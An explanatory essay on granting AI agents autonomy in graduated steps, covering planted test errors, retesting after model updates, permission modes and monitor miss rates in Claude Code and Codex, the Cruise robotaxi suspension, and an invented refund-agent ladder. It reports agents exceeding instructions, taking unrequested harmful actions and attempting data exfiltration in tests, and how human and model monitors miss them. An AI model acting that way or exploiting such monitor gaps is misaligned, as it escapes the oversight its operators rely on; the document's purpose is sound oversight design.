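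Planted targets can improve attention as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, and the students found more of the real targets when the session included planted ones too. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. A shop that plants only wrong amounts may therefore do little to help its employees spot fraud. Planted errors also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the planted airport images look unrealistic.

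For the few refunds that could do serious harm, a second reader may be a better use of reviewers' time than planted errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan. But planted errors give the shop a catch rate, which it needs to interpret the correction rate.

The shop could plant two wrong refunds a day, weighted toward the mistakes it fears most. Software would have to cancel any that an employee approved, and the shop would have to leave all the planted refunds out of the agent's record. Before each promotion, the shop would divide the correction rate by the catch rate and compare the result with the ceiling. If employees had caught only 40% of the planted errors, a correction rate of 4% would count as 10%, and the agent would stay at its current level.

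### What a model update does to an earned rung

An updated agent is a different agent at the same level of autonomy. Shajari doesn't presume that an agent keeps its authority after a change that affects the evidence for that authority, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* treats a certificate as invalid after a model upgrade. But sending every new version back to the lowest level wastes what the organization has learned.

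Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, propose running the new model on inputs from the old model's logs to see how much its behavior has changed. Where it acts as the old model did, the log already contains the outcome. Only the cases where it acts differently need a new run, evidence from similar cases or a worst-case assumption.

Suppose employees have checked 3,000 logged refunds and found that the old model got 12 wrong. The new model proposes the same payment in 2,940 of those cases, including 5 of the 12 mistakes. Employees only need to check its other 60 proposals. If they find 4 wrong, the new model has made 9 mistakes on the same 3,000 refunds.

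This works well for refunds because each claim needs a single decision. In a customer chat, the log is no longer useful after the model's first reply that differs from the logged one, because nobody knows how the customer would have answered. A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same claim also needs several reruns. The method assumes that nothing else has changed, so a new tool or refund policy needs its own test.

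The shop can leave the old version on its rung while it tests the new one, which makes proposals that are not carried out. *Soei* likewise recommends replaying the same tasks on each version. If the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one, it could start one rung below the old one and take a shorter test. If it makes more, it should start on rung 2, where an employee approves every payment.

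Suppliers don't always announce updates, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues warn that a model can change while its name stays the same, which makes the old logs unrepresentative of the current model. The shop could rerun the same 100 old claims every morning and suspend the agent's right to pay claims on its own if the answers changed more than they usually do from one run to the next.

Every update is also another attempt at the promotion test. If a team submits an unready version each month, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass within a year. Any limit on attempts should therefore apply to the team and the kind of task, so that a small change to a prompt doesn't reset the count.

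## Recognising steps that are too large or too small

Careful promotion rules don't help much if a step is the wrong size. The people who work with the agent often react to a bad step before it causes a serious loss. They find a way around a rung, refuse to use it, or stop paying attention at its gate. A company can measure these reactions:

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to measure | Usual remedy |
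| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One promotion removes several safeguards | Too large | Number of checks that disappear between two rungs | Remove them one at a time |
| Users jump to the top rung | Too large | Share of work that starts there, and blanket approvals on lower rungs | Add a rung, or ask fewer questions |
| Agents stay low after passing their tests | Too large | Time between passing and promotion | Split the step, or record why the agent should stay |
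| There is no rung to fall back to | Too large | Share of incidents that led to either no action or complete removal | Write partial restrictions in advance |
| Rungs differ only in name | Too small | Share of logged actions that the two rungs treat differently | Merge them |
| Reviewers approve promotions without scrutiny | Too small | Share of planted unready records that they reject | Hold fewer, larger reviews |
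| Agents move up and down by chance | Too small | Promotions reversed within a month although nothing changed | Use longer records, or merge the rungs |

### Several safeguards removed at once

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files, run commands on a developer's computer and connect to the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three options users originally had: approve each action, set up a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what the agent can reach), or skip the permission checks. The sandbox was safe but took a lot of upkeep, because each new tool needed its own settings. Users who didn't want to maintain one had to choose between approving almost every action and approving almost none.

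In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It began making this the default in August. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the normal starting point for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The main modes are:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user | What the user still approves |
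| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Read files and propose changes | The plan, before any edits |
| Manual | Little beyond reading files | Most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edit files and run common file commands in the working folder | Most other commands |
| Auto | Edit project files, and take other actions that the second model allows | Little, unless the second model keeps blocking the agent |
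| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few especially dangerous actions |

Going straight from manual to bypass removes the user's approval of edits, commands and network access in one step. "Accept edits" mainly removes approval of edits, so a good record of edits is relevant evidence for that promotion. In auto mode, a second model checks commands instead of the user, so the evidence for that step has to include the second model's error rate.

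A designer can find such steps before anyone uses the ladder by listing the checks at each level and counting how many the next level removes. If a step removes more than one check, each removal needs its own evidence or its own promotion.

### Users who jump to the top rung

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. It describes a growing problem of approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop looking closely at them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

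The ways users avoided the prompts are stronger evidence. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 48% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing either every shell command or every command for a scripting language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Many people who were nominally still in manual mode had therefore given up much of its protection.

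OpenAI had the same problem with its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that users could choose only between a default mode with frequent approvals and "Full Access", which enforced no limits on what Codex could do on the user's computer. Some users switched to Full Access out of frustration with the default, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that began with "python".

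*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

Some users who give up approvals continue to supervise in another way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

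Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections, and users who dislike the tool may leave before their 750th session. A company has more reason to worry if automatic approvals rise while interruptions fall, because then users are not replacing approvals with interruptions.

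The simplest remedy is often to ask the user fewer questions. In one illustrative set of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review, OpenAI's new intermediate level, sent them to a separate AI agent, which approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so the user had to answer only three questions.

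OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who still see too many harmless requests to adjust the sandbox before they make the reviewer more lenient. Another option is to block the top level of autonomy, as the settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* do by requiring the agent to stay inside its sandbox. That only works if the level below is tolerable, since people who can't switch off the prompts can still approve them without reading.

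### How well the middle rung checks the agent

An intermediate rung is useful only if its checks work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for theirs, and Anthropic has also tested people:

| Check | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | One dangerous request shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | 86% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The same requests | 11% |
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
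| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Invented cases in which the agent exceeds its instructions | 9.7% |

The early version of auto mode also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%.

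The comparison with people is probably unfair to careful developers, because the paid testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

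Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. A calculation shows how the same rung can help users overall and still make some of them less safe. Suppose 1,000 dangerous actions are spread evenly over all sessions, a quarter of which run in bypass mode and the rest under manual approval:

| | Missed in former bypass sessions | Missed in former manual sessions | Total |
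| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before, if reviewers miss 86% | 250 | 645 | 895 |
| Before, if reviewers miss 5% | 250 | 38 | 288 |
| Everyone in auto mode, which misses 17% | 43 | 128 | 170 |

Auto mode reduces the total number of missed dangerous actions even if the manual reviewers were excellent, because the bypass sessions had no review at all. But if the excellent reviewers switched to auto mode, their sessions would let through more than three times as many dangerous actions as before. A company that adds a middle level of autonomy should therefore keep the lower level available for them.

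Some users already switch to a lower level of autonomy for sensitive work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command himself when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they don't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that the boundary should depend on the action as well as on the agent's general record.

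Good code doesn't show that the agent acted safely either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code, and that little is known about whether people who review code carefully are equally careful with permission requests. A gate that gives a coding agent more freedom to act should require a review of its action log as well as its code.

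### Agents that stay low

People may also refuse to take a large step. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated the approval prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow. According to Vorwerck, one engineer started building an intermediate level himself. A small AI model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode arrived.

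A workaround like this is useful because it shows which actions staff think need a person. Where there is no workaround, a company can measure how long agents stay on a rung after passing the test for the next one. If the refund agent has met the standard for rung 6 for six months and the manager still won't promote it, more clean refunds probably won't change the manager's mind. The shop should ask which part of the promotion the manager can't defend. If it's the monthly audit, the shop could give the agent the higher limit with a weekly check instead.

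Anthropic sees a similar gap in the use of Claude Code and calls it a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that turn length would have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

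These figures show that people were giving the agent more freedom, but they are weak evidence that its permissions were too low. A turn may last 45 seconds because the task takes that long, and an agent's ability to finish a task doesn't show how much damage it would do if it failed. Some agents should stay at their current level, like ExxonMobil's equipment adviser, whose mistakes nobody can reverse. The company should record that decision and the reason for it, so that nobody keeps collecting evidence for an increase in autonomy that has been ruled out.

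### No rung to fall back to: Cruise in San Francisco

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, may have taken a step that was too large. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) reports that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 on 10 August 2023 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

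But CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) shows that the vote changed less than it appeared to:

| Type of ride | Before the vote | After the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid, with no driver | Part of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Whole city, all hours |
| Unpaid, with no driver | Whole city, all hours | No change |
| Paid, with a safety driver | Whole city, all hours | No change |

Cruise's cars could already drive around the whole city with nobody at the wheel. Permission to charge gave the company a reason to run many more of them, and the CPUC set no limit on fleet size. San Francisco had asked for smaller steps that would keep the service away from downtown and peak hours and let the fleet grow only by fixed amounts. In seven months of 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, and most of the cars belonged to Cruise. The CPUC replied that its rules prescribed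 no particular progression and that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely.

Within days of the vote, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. Smaller steps would probably have limited this kind of disruption, because fewer cars on quieter streets can block fewer people.

Smaller steps would have done less to prevent what happened on 2 October. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The fault could have appeared at any earlier driverless stage. A smaller fleet would have made it less likely to appear that autumn, but requiring more safe miles before expanding would have been unlikely to reveal it. San Francisco's analysis covered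 about 790,000 miles of Cruise's driving. Even if no car had dragged anyone in that distance, the analysis would have ruled out only rates above one case per 260,000 miles.

Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the dragging could have been avoided by a safety driver, or by a rule that the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after it hits a pedestrian. If he is right, removing the driver was the step that mattered most, and that happened before the August vote. Testing how the car behaves after a collision would have given better evidence for that step than more ordinary driving.

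The suspension also had a cause largely unrelated to the size of any step. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as its two main reasons that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company didn't tell officials about the dragging when it met them the next morning, although more than 100 employees knew. A law firm hired by Cruise found no proof of intent to deceive. It reported that Cruise had tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

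CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gave Waymo the same citywide permission that Cruise received that day. Waymo's step was slightly larger on paper, because it had not previously been allowed to charge for driverless rides in the city, yet it kept its permit. With only two companies and one rare accident, the difference could be luck, but it makes it unlikely that step size alone explains Cruise's suspension.

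Step size explains the official response better. In August, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers since it began authorising self-driving cars. The DMV clearly wanted a milder option in August, although its low number of actions overall may simply mean it had few problems to deal with. When it did suspend Cruise, the company went from running an unlimited driverless service to being allowed only to test with a safety driver in every car.

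Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. The company can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem. These options might have helped in August. In October, the DMV might still have had good reason to suspend Cruise, because it couldn't rely on a partial restriction if it didn't trust the company's reports.

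An organisation can check its ladder by counting the past incidents that led either to no action or to complete removal. If nearly all did, it needs something in between. The shop could decide in advance that a run of wrong refunds halves the payment limit, and that any sign of fraud brings back approval for that kind of claim only.

### Rungs that differ only in name

Steps that are too small cause less dramatic problems than steps that are too large, but they take up time and attention that the larger steps need. One test is to take 1,000 recent actions from the agent's log and apply the rules of two neighbouring rungs to each. If raising the refund limit from $25 to $27 would change what happens to only three of them, a four-week gate between the rungs is hard to justify. The shop should merge the two rungs unless those three actions are unusually dangerous.

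The test has to use the permissions in force. As documented, Claude Code's manual mode and bypass mode are far apart, but they are nearly the same for a user who has allowed every shell command. Anthropic made auto mode ignore such broad rules, so that the second model still reviews the commands. Merging manual and bypass modes would be the wrong remedy, because users still need the protection that manual mode was supposed to provide.

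### Promotions that nobody examines

Smaller steps also require more decisions. If the shop has ten kinds of claim with five gates each, and repeats every gate after each monthly model update, its managers will make 600 promotion decisions a year. With two gates for each kind of claim, they would make 240.

Claude Code users seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. According to Anthropic, they rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a plan over a matter of taste. The experiment with paid testers gives better evidence of fatigue, since the testers stopped about 17% of dangerous requests early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

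*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The same may be true of a string of approved promotions. To test this, the shop could occasionally include the record of an agent that clearly isn't ready and see whether the manager rejects it. If managers approve several such records, the shop should combine gates. Small increases in the payment limit could happen automatically within one rung, with a fixed cap on losses. Managers would then have more time for the promotions that end a check or greatly raise the possible harm.

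### Agents that move up and down by chance

If the standards for neighbouring rungs are too close together, an agent can change rungs without getting better or worse. Suppose the shop reassigns its agent each evening based on that day's 200 refunds. The agent goes to the top rung if employees corrected at most 1% of the refunds, to the middle rung if they corrected at most 2%, and to the bottom rung otherwise. An agent with a steady correction rate of 1.5% belongs on the middle rung, but it would be there on only 40% of days and would change rungs on about 63% of days.

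If the shop instead decided every ten days, using 2,000 refunds, the agent would be on the right rung about 93% of the time and would move about once in eight reviews. Merging two rungs or setting a separate threshold for demotion would also help. To find out whether it has this problem, the shop can count the promotions it reversed within a month and check whether the agent, its work or its reviewers had changed. If they usually hadn't, the moves were probably caused by noise in the measurements.

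Claude Code's demotion rule is fairly resistant to mistaken blocks. A session returns to manual approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. At the early version's 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks, an agent that did nothing wrong would take about 5,000 actions on average to reach 20. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely rare if each were independent, but an agent that retries the same harmless action may be wrongly blocked each time. The user can then approve the action and switch the session back to auto mode.

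## A worked example: designing a ladder for an agent that issues refunds

The firm in this example and its figures are invented. The firm sells household goods online in Britain and pays 200 refunds a day, none above £1,000. An AI agent prepares each refund, and an employee spends two minutes checking it before it is paid, so checking takes six hours and 40 minutes a day. The firm wants the agent to pay some refunds alone. It will accept an average loss of £200 a day from wrong refunds, and assumes it never gets that money back.

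That last assumption is nearly true for card payments. According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, a business that uses Stripe to process payments has only a very short time to cancel a refund. After that, it has to charge the customer again.

The firm could also skip the ladder, because software that issues refunds on its own is already on sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes customer-service agents that process refunds without human intervention, and PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS expanded its range of agents a year later.

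### What counts as a wrong refund

The firm has to define a failure before it counts any, because the definition can decide whether the agent passes. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that answers questions about a referral scheme. Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of its conversations but a critical error in only 0.7% (5 of 722; 95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). The agent passed because the company's 5% limit applied to critical errors.

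A 5% limit on the failure rate may be reasonable for an agent that can only read records and answer questions. But if the invented firm's agent could pay refunds of up to £1,000 on its own, a 5% failure rate could cost £10,000 a day.

The firm counts a refund as wrong if the policy doesn't allow it, if it goes to the wrong customer, or if the amount is too high or too low. Tests of business agents suggest where to look for such mistakes. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), one task involves two customer accounts that look alike, and another involves a ticket in which the customer claims a staff member has already agreed to a full refund.

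Refunds that are too low need attention because they cost the firm nothing, so nobody in its accounts department will notice them. In one task from *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tests, agents had to credit a customer for two returns after deducting fees. All four models tested made the same mistake, deducting the fees from the credit and then charging them again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts and usually left the customer $344.20 short. A second AI model might therefore be a poor check on the first.

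A wrongly refused refund also saves the firm money at the customer's expense. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's competition and consumer regulator, says that a business is as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. So the firm doesn't let the agent refuse a refund on any rung. The agent sends an employee any claim it would refuse, and the 200 refunds a day are only the ones it proposes to pay.

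### From a loss limit to a number of refunds

The firm considers four caps on what the agent may pay on its own: £50, £100, £500 and £1,000. It assumes all 200 refunds equal the cap, so the tolerated failure rate at a £50 cap is £200 / (200 × £50), or 2%. The failure-free formula gives the number of correct refunds needed at 95% confidence.

A record of small refunds may reveal little about large ones, so the firm counts only refunds of the size that each cap would newly release:

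| Cap | Tolerated failure rate | Correct refunds needed | Newly released refunds a day | Days needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £50 | 2% | 149 | 120 | 2 |
| £100 | 1% | 299 | 40 | 8 |
| £500 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 30 | 50 |
| £1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | 300 |

The firm can get the daily numbers by applying each cap to last month's log. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes this kind of replay for a system that records every action an agent proposes before allowing or blocking it. The firm can see which refunds a different cap would have released without running the agent again, but not whether those refunds were correct.

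All four counts can start on the first day, because the agent prepares refunds of every size and an employee checks any above the cap. If the firm started each count only after the previous promotion, the climb would take 360 days instead of 300.

### The bottleneck above £500

Only ten refunds a day exceed £500, so the last gate takes 300 days even if the agent never makes a mistake. A test that allowed one mistake would need 4,742 refunds, or 475 days. The supplier would probably replace the model before either test ended.

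Gathering all this evidence would save employees only the 20 minutes a day they spend checking the ten refunds above £500. Checking the 120 smallest takes four hours. The firm therefore decides that employees will keep approving refunds above £500. Shajari calls this kind of limit a ceiling, the most authority that an agent's owner will allow it, however good its evidence.

The two-minute estimate may be too low for these refunds. In the trial by Stoianov and colleagues, operators spent an average of 72 seconds per conversation using the new agent and 110 seconds using the old bot. If they spent no time on the conversations that the software closed alone, they spent about six minutes on each of the others with the new agent and five with the old bot. The new agent had probably taken over the easier conversations. At six minutes each, the ten large refunds would still take only an hour a day.

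### Jumping straight to £1,000

Before deciding on the ceiling, the firm had sketched a ladder with four promotions. It started with an employee approving everything:

| Draft rung | Agent pays alone | Check on those payments | Earliest day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing | Every one, before payment | 1 |
| B | Up to £50 | Every one, that evening | 2 |
| C | Up to £100 | Every one, that evening | 8 |
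| D | Up to £500 | One in ten, that evening | 50 |
| E | Up to £1,000 | One in ten, that evening | 300 |

A manager suggests going directly from A to E. The firm could do this after 2,995 correct refunds of any size, which takes 15 days, or wait for 2,995 refunds above £500:

| | Jump after 15 days | Jump after 300 days | Draft ladder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds above £500 in the record | 150 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
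| First day the agent can pay alone | 15 | 300 | 2 |
| Employee checks in 300 days | 8,700 (290 hours) | 60,000 (2,000 hours) | 17,250 (575 hours) |
| Daily loss if the error rate turns out to be 1% | £2,000 | £2,000 | £200 at the £100 cap |

The early jump saves the most work, but 150 large refunds without a mistake rule out only failure rates above about 2%. The late jump rests on good evidence, but employees keep checking refunds under £50 for 298 days after the agent has met the standard for paying them.

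The last row matters even for the late jump, because the agent's error rate might rise to 1% afterwards if dishonest customers noticed that nobody read their claims before payment. With 20 spot checks a day, employees would have an 18% chance each day of finding a wrong refund. Finding the first one would take five and a half days on average, by which time the firm could have lost £11,000.

On rung C, employees check all 160 payments in the evening. They would have an 80% chance of finding at least one wrong refund on the first day, when the expected loss is at most £200.

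### Merging one rung and splitting another

Rung B adds no protection. For six days before the cap rises to £100, it lets the agent pay small refunds that an employee would otherwise approve first. It also saves no work, because employees still check all 200 refunds a day, some before payment and some after. The firm merges B into C because B's only benefit is that about 720 customers get their money a few hours sooner.

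The step from C to D is too large. It raises the cap fivefold and cuts the evening checks from all payments to one in ten. Checks fall from 200 a day to 29, so this step accounts for nearly all of the ladder's labour savings and much of its risk.

The firm splits it into three steps. First, it samples the refunds up to £100 instead of checking them all. Then it raises the cap to £500 but spends each evening checking every refund above £100. Finally, it samples those as well.

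Factories have standard rules for moving from checking every item to checking a sample. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011) preserves a set of former US military sampling plans. In the simplest plan, inspectors check every item until a certain number in a row are free of defects, then check a random fraction. When they find a defect in the sample, they return to checking every item and restart the count.

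For a sample of one in ten, ASTM requires 138 good items in a row to keep the average share of defects that get through at or below 0.79%, however bad the process is. At the £100 cap, that rate would cost the firm at most £158 a day. Lowering the limit to 0.198% requires 550 good items in a row. At the £500 cap, that lower rate would cost at most £198 a day.

These runs are shorter than the 299 and 1,497 in the firm's own table because they only have to limit the average loss over a long period, including the days of full inspection, not show that the agent is good. An agent with a 2% error rate has a 6% chance of getting any given 138 refunds in a row right. If it did, employees would find an error in the sample after 500 more refunds on average, about ten of them wrong. Unlimited retries are acceptable here because a bad agent soon loses its promotion.

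The plan also needs employees who can go back to checking everything at short notice, and it assumes they will spot the defects. ASTM requires a second inspector to recheck some of the items that passed, and the count restarts if that inspector finds a defect. The firm adopts this rule for its evening checks.

### The finished ladder

| Rung | Agent pays alone | What employees check each day | Gate | What moves the agent down |
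| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | All 200 before payment | None | |
| 2 | Up to £100 | 40 before payment, 160 in the evening | 299 correct in a row between £50 and £100 (day 8) | Six wrong in one evening: to rung 1 |
| 3 | Up to £100 | 40 before payment, 16 in the evening | Four weeks on rung 2, ending with 138 correct in a row (day 36) | One wrong in the sample: to rung 2 until 138 in a row are correct |
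| 4 | Up to £500 | 10 before payment, all 30 above £100 and 16 smaller ones in the evening | 1,497 correct in a row between £100 and £500 (day 50) | Two wrong above £100 in a week: to rung 3 |
| 5 | Up to £500 | 10 before payment, 19 in the evening | Four weeks on rung 4, ending with 550 correct in a row above £100 (day 78) | One wrong above £100 in the sample: to rung 4 until 550 in a row are correct |

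The finished ladder has five rungs, like the draft, but no step changes both the cap and the checking of refunds the agent already pays. Over 300 days, it requires about 16,000 checks, slightly fewer than the draft. Staff time falls from 400 minutes a day on rungs 1 and 2 to 112 on rungs 3 and 4, and to 58 on rung 5.

A manager has to approve the agent's first promotion to each rung. After a demotion from rung 3 or 5 for a single error, the agent can return automatically once it completes the required run. A payment to the wrong customer sends it to rung 1 from any rung, and a new model has to be retested under the rules for updates. On rungs 4 and 5, an error in the sample of small refunds brings back full checks for refunds up to £100 but doesn't change the checks on larger ones.

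The other triggers allow for some bad luck. On rung 2, an agent with an error rate at the 1% limit has less than a 1% chance of making six wrong refunds in an evening, while one with a 5% error rate has an 82% chance. On rung 4, an agent at the 0.2% limit has a 7% chance of demotion in any week, while one that gets 1% of the larger refunds wrong has a 62% chance.

The four-week minimums give customers time to react to the new arrangement. On rung 2, the agent could issue 138 correct refunds in a single day, before anyone outside the firm noticed that it was issuing them on its own.

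The days in the table are the earliest possible. An agent with half the error rate the £500 cap allows has only a 22% chance of getting 1,497 refunds right in a row. A test that allows two mistakes would raise its chance of passing to 39% but take about 105 days. The firm might prefer the longer test, since the agent would spend the extra time on rung 3, which already provides most of the savings.

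Payment software can enforce the caps. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that hold a refund for approval if it exceeds a chosen amount. Refunds requested with an AI agent's access key need approval by default, as on rung 1. Setting the amount to £100 or £500 would move the agent to a higher rung, and the firm can require a second person to approve changes to the rule itself. The firm still has to do the evening checks itself. The CMA guidance calls for regular review by someone with appropriate experience, so the firm keeps checking a sample even on rung 5.

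### When the number of rungs changes

Changing one assumption at a time shows what the five rungs depend on. A rung counts as within reach here if the agent could get to it in about 100 days:

| Change | Days to £100 | Days to £500 | Days to £1,000 | Rungs within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 50 | 300 | 5 |
| 20 refunds a day, same £200 limit | 8 | 50 | 299 | 5 |
| 20 refunds a day, £20 limit | 75 | 499 | 2,995 | 3 |
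| Separate loss limit for each size of refund | 6 | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| Store credit that employees can cancel | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6 |

A firm with a tenth of the refunds and the same loss limit can tolerate a failure rate ten times as high. It needs about a tenth of the evidence but gathers it at a tenth of the speed, so climbing the ladder takes about as many days. If the loss limit shrinks in proportion to the business, reaching the £500 cap takes more than a year and the ladder ends at rung 3. A firm that small might not want even three rungs, because checking all 20 of its daily refunds takes only 40 minutes.

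If the firm sets a separate loss limit for each size of refund, it no longer has to assume that all 200 refunds are at the cap. Suppose it allows losses of £50 a day on refunds up to £100, £50 on those between £100 and £500, and £100 on those above £500. Ten refunds a day of £1,000 can then fail 1% of the time, which takes 299 correct refunds to show instead of 2,995. Refunds up to £100 need 958, and those between £100 and £500 need 898. The total limit is still £200 a day, but the agent could reach the £1,000 cap in 30 days. The ladder would gain two rungs, one with full evening checks and one with a sample.

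The calculation holds only if software limits the agent to 160, 30 and 10 refunds of the three sizes each day and sends the rest to an employee. Otherwise, fraudsters could submit hundreds of large claims. Stripe can limit the number of requests in a given period, though the firm might need its own software to count each size separately. The two extra rungs would save only 18 minutes a day, so they make sense mainly if customers with large refunds are waiting too long for their money.

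Reversible payments also help by reducing the loss from errors. Suppose the firm issues store credit, and employees find and cancel 90% of the wrong credits each evening before anyone spends them. The firm then loses a tenth as much at any given error rate, so it can tolerate ten times as many errors while it checks everything. The £1,000 cap then requires 299 correct refunds and becomes a sixth rung, with every refund checked in the evening. Checking only a sample would still require much stronger evidence, because employees can't cancel wrong credits they haven't checked.

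Bank transfers don't offer this option. Pay.UK's *How Faster Payments work* states that nobody can cancel a transfer on Britain's near-instant payment system once it is sent, although banks follow a set procedure to help recover mistaken payments. The firm could hold each transfer until an employee checked it that evening, but that would be approval before payment, so the agent would still be on rung 1.
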